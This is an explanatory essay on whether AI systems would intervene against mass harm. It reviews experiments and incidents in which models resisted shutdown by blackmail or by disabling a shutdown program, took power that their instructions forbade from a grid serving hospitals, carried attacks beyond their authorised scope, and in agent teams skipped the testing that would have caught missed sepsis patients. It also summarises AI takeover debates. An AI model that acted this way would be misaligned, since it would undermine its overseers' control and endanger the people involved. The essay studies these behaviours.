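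In *Survival at Any Cost?*, Mohammadi and Yavari (2025) tested how far models would go to keep running. They put four copies of the same model into a text-based game in which each copy tried to last 13 turns. Each copy used one unit of power per turn and dropped out when it had none left. The copies could draw up to 5 units a turn from a shared battery or give power to each other. They could also take 10 units from a grid that, according to their instructions, supplied human hospitals and homes. The instructions forbade taking power from the grid and called it a major ethical violation.

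The game ran 570 times in all, with 11 models that are now old. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid. At the other extreme, the four copies of a model together used it up to 36 times in a game, out of at most 52 turns. Scarcity significantly changed how often five of the models used the grid. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, used it an average of 19.7 times when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce.

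When power was plentiful, the copies started with enough to last the whole game without taking any, so most of Qwen's use of the grid had nothing to do with survival. A low weight on humans, or the possibility that the model treated it all as a game, explains that use better than a high r does. The copies also gave each other almost no power. In the harsh version, models that respected the ban survived only about half the time, although equal shares of the battery would have kept every copy running.

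Aengus Lynch and colleagues ran the best-known shutdown tests in 2025, on 16 models from several companies. In one scenario, a model handling email for a fictional company learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Several models threatened to reveal the affair. Instructing the models not to blackmail anyone made this less common but did not stop it. According to Chin, Anthropic's newer models rarely or never do it.

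Palisade, a research group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still disabled the program in 7. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied. Models resisted more when they read that they would never run again. This is consistent with a backup making shutdown less of a loss, but the more dramatic wording may also have had an effect.

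*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) draws cautious conclusions from such tests, rating the evidence for self-preservation as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the studies and is not a probability. In the scenarios of Lynch and colleagues, a harmful act was the only way left to achieve the model's goal, so the models may have been solving a puzzle or playing a role. Some models reasoned about their value to the company instead of their own survival. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025.

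Some models have clearly acted to avoid being shut down, whatever the reason. But a model that resists shutdown in a puzzle might still report a massacre, particularly if reporting it was unlikely to lead to shutdown. None of these experiments measured what a model would give up to stop another system from hurting people.

### Who sets the value of a human life?

Developers can change how an AI system behaves towards humans, but nobody can retrain a cabinet to care more about foreigners. In some runs of the survival game, the program responded to each use of the grid by adding a message to the model's input, such as "I feel a strong sense of guilt". Qwen's average under scarcity fell from 31.3 uses to 6.9, and to 3.9 when the program also kept a record of the earlier messages. Putting moral instructions in the prompt from the start reduced it only to 20.8. If a few lines of text can change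 behaviour this much, the weight on humans (w) is easy to raise, but other lines could presumably lower it again.

A harder question is whose judgement an AI system should be trained to follow. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained models on different sets of written principles. One set described a virtuous agent with its own projects and sense of worth, and another described a subordinate agent that accepts human authority. The subordinate models were the least inclined to seek power or freedom from monitoring, but they were also the easiest to misuse, for example to make weapons or spread misinformation. The virtuous models were good at refusing such requests but were more inclined to seek power and independence.

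The study did not include a bystander test, but it suggests a dilemma. A subordinate system would probably obey an operator who ordered it to ignore a massacre. A virtuous system would be more likely to act anyway, but humans would find it harder to stop if it had misjudged the situation.

An AI system can also have something like a domestic constituency (d), since humans can reward it, retrain it or stop paying for it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such influence may not last. It argues that states have served their citizens largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that states living on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily because they need them less. It predicts that other states will become more like these oil states as AI takes over human work. Automated security forces would also have fewer, if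 any, people who might refuse an order.

The argument is plausible, but its main evidence is an analogy, and not every oil state fits it. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still serves its citizens well, probably because it was a democracy before it found any. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which critiques this kind of scenario, points out that it assumes uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has not stopped yet, so humans may have limited time to build institutions that would keep d positive.

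Even while humans remain in control of AI systems, the people in control may not be the victims. Rwanda's Tutsi could not vote in US elections, and people attacked by a harmful AI system might likewise have no influence over the company that runs a system able to help them.

### Sparing humans when it costs almost nothing

If humans lost all power over AI systems, d would be zero and human safety would depend on w. Researchers disagree about whether even a tiny w is likely.

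Yudkowsky thinks an AI system far more capable than humans would not spare them unless it cared about them. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he imagines such a system collecting all the Sun's energy. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would mean giving up about 4.5 ten-billionths of that energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it but would not spend it on a goal that is not his. Soares makes a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?* about a system that does not care about humans at all.

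The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objects to the assumption that AI systems would be completely indifferent to people. He points out that humans give well over a millionth of their resources to creatures too weak to reward or threaten them. A system that gave less than a trillionth would be a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we know. Developers also train AI systems on human writing and reward them for treating people well. Nothing in training works strongly against a very small amount of kindness, so he sees no good reason to expect them to have none. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about a half.

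Soares replies that most of the many ways to care about weak creatures would not leave humans alive and well. A system might care somewhat about creatures like us but prefer another use of the same resources. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would rather teach it about friendship than simply grant its wishes.

A system that used a millionth of the Sun's energy for humans would have more than 2,000 times what it needed to leave the gap for Earth's sunlight. A trillionth would be too little. But the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, so a trillionth is still some 400 trillion watts, and Yudkowsky notes that 8 billion human bodies run on 800 billion watts. A system that used only a trillionth could therefore keep everyone alive even after taking Earth's sunlight, if it chose to help that way.

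American officials surely gave Rwandan lives some weight in 1994, yet their government refused measures that would have required almost nothing of it. A little concern may therefore not be enough to make an AI system act. Some of the reasons for the American inaction might not apply to AI systems. Officials were busy with Haiti and Bosnia, whereas a system with many copies would still have time to consider jamming a radio station. But officials also feared that a small step would commit them to a larger one, and an AI system could reason the same way if giving a warning might draw it into a fight.

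Rwanda was also a harder case than the one Christiano and Yudkowsky dispute, which is whether an AI system would refrain from killing humans for their resources. Protecting humans from another system requires more, because the bystander has to notice the harm, decide to act and perhaps make an enemy. Christiano claims only that AI systems might make a trivial effort for humans.

### Tasks, orders and allies

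Among an AI system's other interests (o), its assigned task may matter most. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident and inserted a reminder that the task covered only the systems it named. The model stopped at once in 90 per cent of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more steps after reading it. Momentum on the original task was enough to make it disregard the harm, even without a rival goal. A system working on a company's accounts might disregard signs of an atrocity in the same way.

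Orders also affect whether a model acts. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Such respect for authorisation is reassuring when a model might do harm, but it could also make a model that is a bystander to harm wait for permission that never comes.

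Developers have good reasons to want that restraint. A system that attacked others whenever it judged them to be committing an atrocity would be dangerous if it was wrong, and Mythos 5 shows how wrong a capable model can be about its surroundings. Developers can avoid much of this problem by authorising, in advance, measures that take little effort. A standing instruction to alert named people to mass violence would let the system help without permitting it to use force.

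A bystander system might also gain from cooperating with the harmful one, as Nixon gained from his ties to Yahya Khan. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this on a larger scale. The incidents Anthropic examined provide no evidence either way, since each involved one copy of a model working alone.

### Leaving it to the other agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents leave safety to one another. In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which was fatal if missed. The program was meant to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them, which would bring the average cost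 to at least $1,445.

In some runs, a single agent did the job. In others, one agent divided the work among eight more, all running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

The researchers then looked for diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists had found among human bystanders. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, less likely to discover that it would miss patients and, if they discovered this, less likely to try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. In a second task, recommending news articles, the gaps were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained a smaller share of them.

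Group chats and reviews of each other's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's part of the program, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. The most reliable remedy was to name a lead and also have the manager write down the safety requirements, which raised the share by 32 points. This fits East Timor, where governments acted quickly once it was clear that Australia would lead.

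However, each agent had been given one part of the program, and keeping to it was a way of following instructions. The agents were probably not waiting for someone else to volunteer, so competing tasks may explain the result just as well as diffusion of responsibility does. All the models were also Anthropic's, and the danger came from the team's own work, not from an outside attacker.

Identical copies of an AI system could in theory do better than separate governments. In the volunteer's dilemma, each actor hopes to benefit from another's sacrifice. But if every copy receives the same information and always makes the same choice, either all of them act or none does. Each copy gets the benefit b minus the cost c if they all act, and nothing otherwise. Since c is less than b, they should all act.

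They can waste less effort by sharing a rule but letting chance decide which of them act:

1. Each of n copies stays out with the same probability, x, and draws its own random number.
2. At least one copy acts with probability 1 − x^n, and each copy has to pay with probability 1 − x. On average, each gets b × (1 − x^n) − c × (1 − x).
3. This average is highest when x^(n−1) = c/(nb).
4. The chance that nobody acts is then x^n = (c/(nb))^(n/(n−1)).

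If acting costs half of what the rescue is worth, as in the example with governments, the results are:

| Number able to help | Nobody acts, separate governments | Nobody acts, identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 46% | 4% |
| 15 | 48% | 3% |

Copies with serial numbers could do even better by agreeing that copy number one always acts. But all of this requires each copy to treat its choice as settling what the others choose. Philosophers disagree about whether that is rational, because no copy's choice causes another's.

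In practice, running on the same model has not been enough to prevent such failures. The copies in the survival game hardly helped one another, and the nine agents in each sepsis team let safety decline. The agents in both cases had different positions or roles, so they faced different choices.

Copies of an AI model also share its faults. If 30 per cent of AI models never helped, a group of four unrelated models would almost always include one willing to help, but there would be a 30 per cent chance that four copies of the same model would all fail to help. A mistaken belief that the victims were simulated could spread to every copy at once.

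### Which reasons carry over?

| Reason for standing by | Does it carry over to AI systems? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Too little information | Partly: they may see more but doubt that it is real | Moderate: a few real incidents and follow-up tests, all at one company |
| No one demands action | Yes, if humans can no longer reward or correct them | Weak: mainly an analogy with oil states |
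| Fear of losses | Partly: losing one copy matters little, but shutdown or retraining may matter more | Weak to moderate: some models resist shutdown in artificial tests |
| Other interests | Yes, especially assigned tasks and operators' orders | Moderate for tasks and orders; conjecture for alliances between AI systems |
| Doubt that action would work | Only if the harmful system is stronger or out of reach | Weak: tests of monitors inside one company |
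| Waiting for someone else | Yes in teams with divided tasks; identical copies might avoid it | Moderate for teams; theory only for copies |
| Low weight on the victims' lives | Depends on training | Moderate that training and prompts change behaviour; conjecture for far more capable systems |
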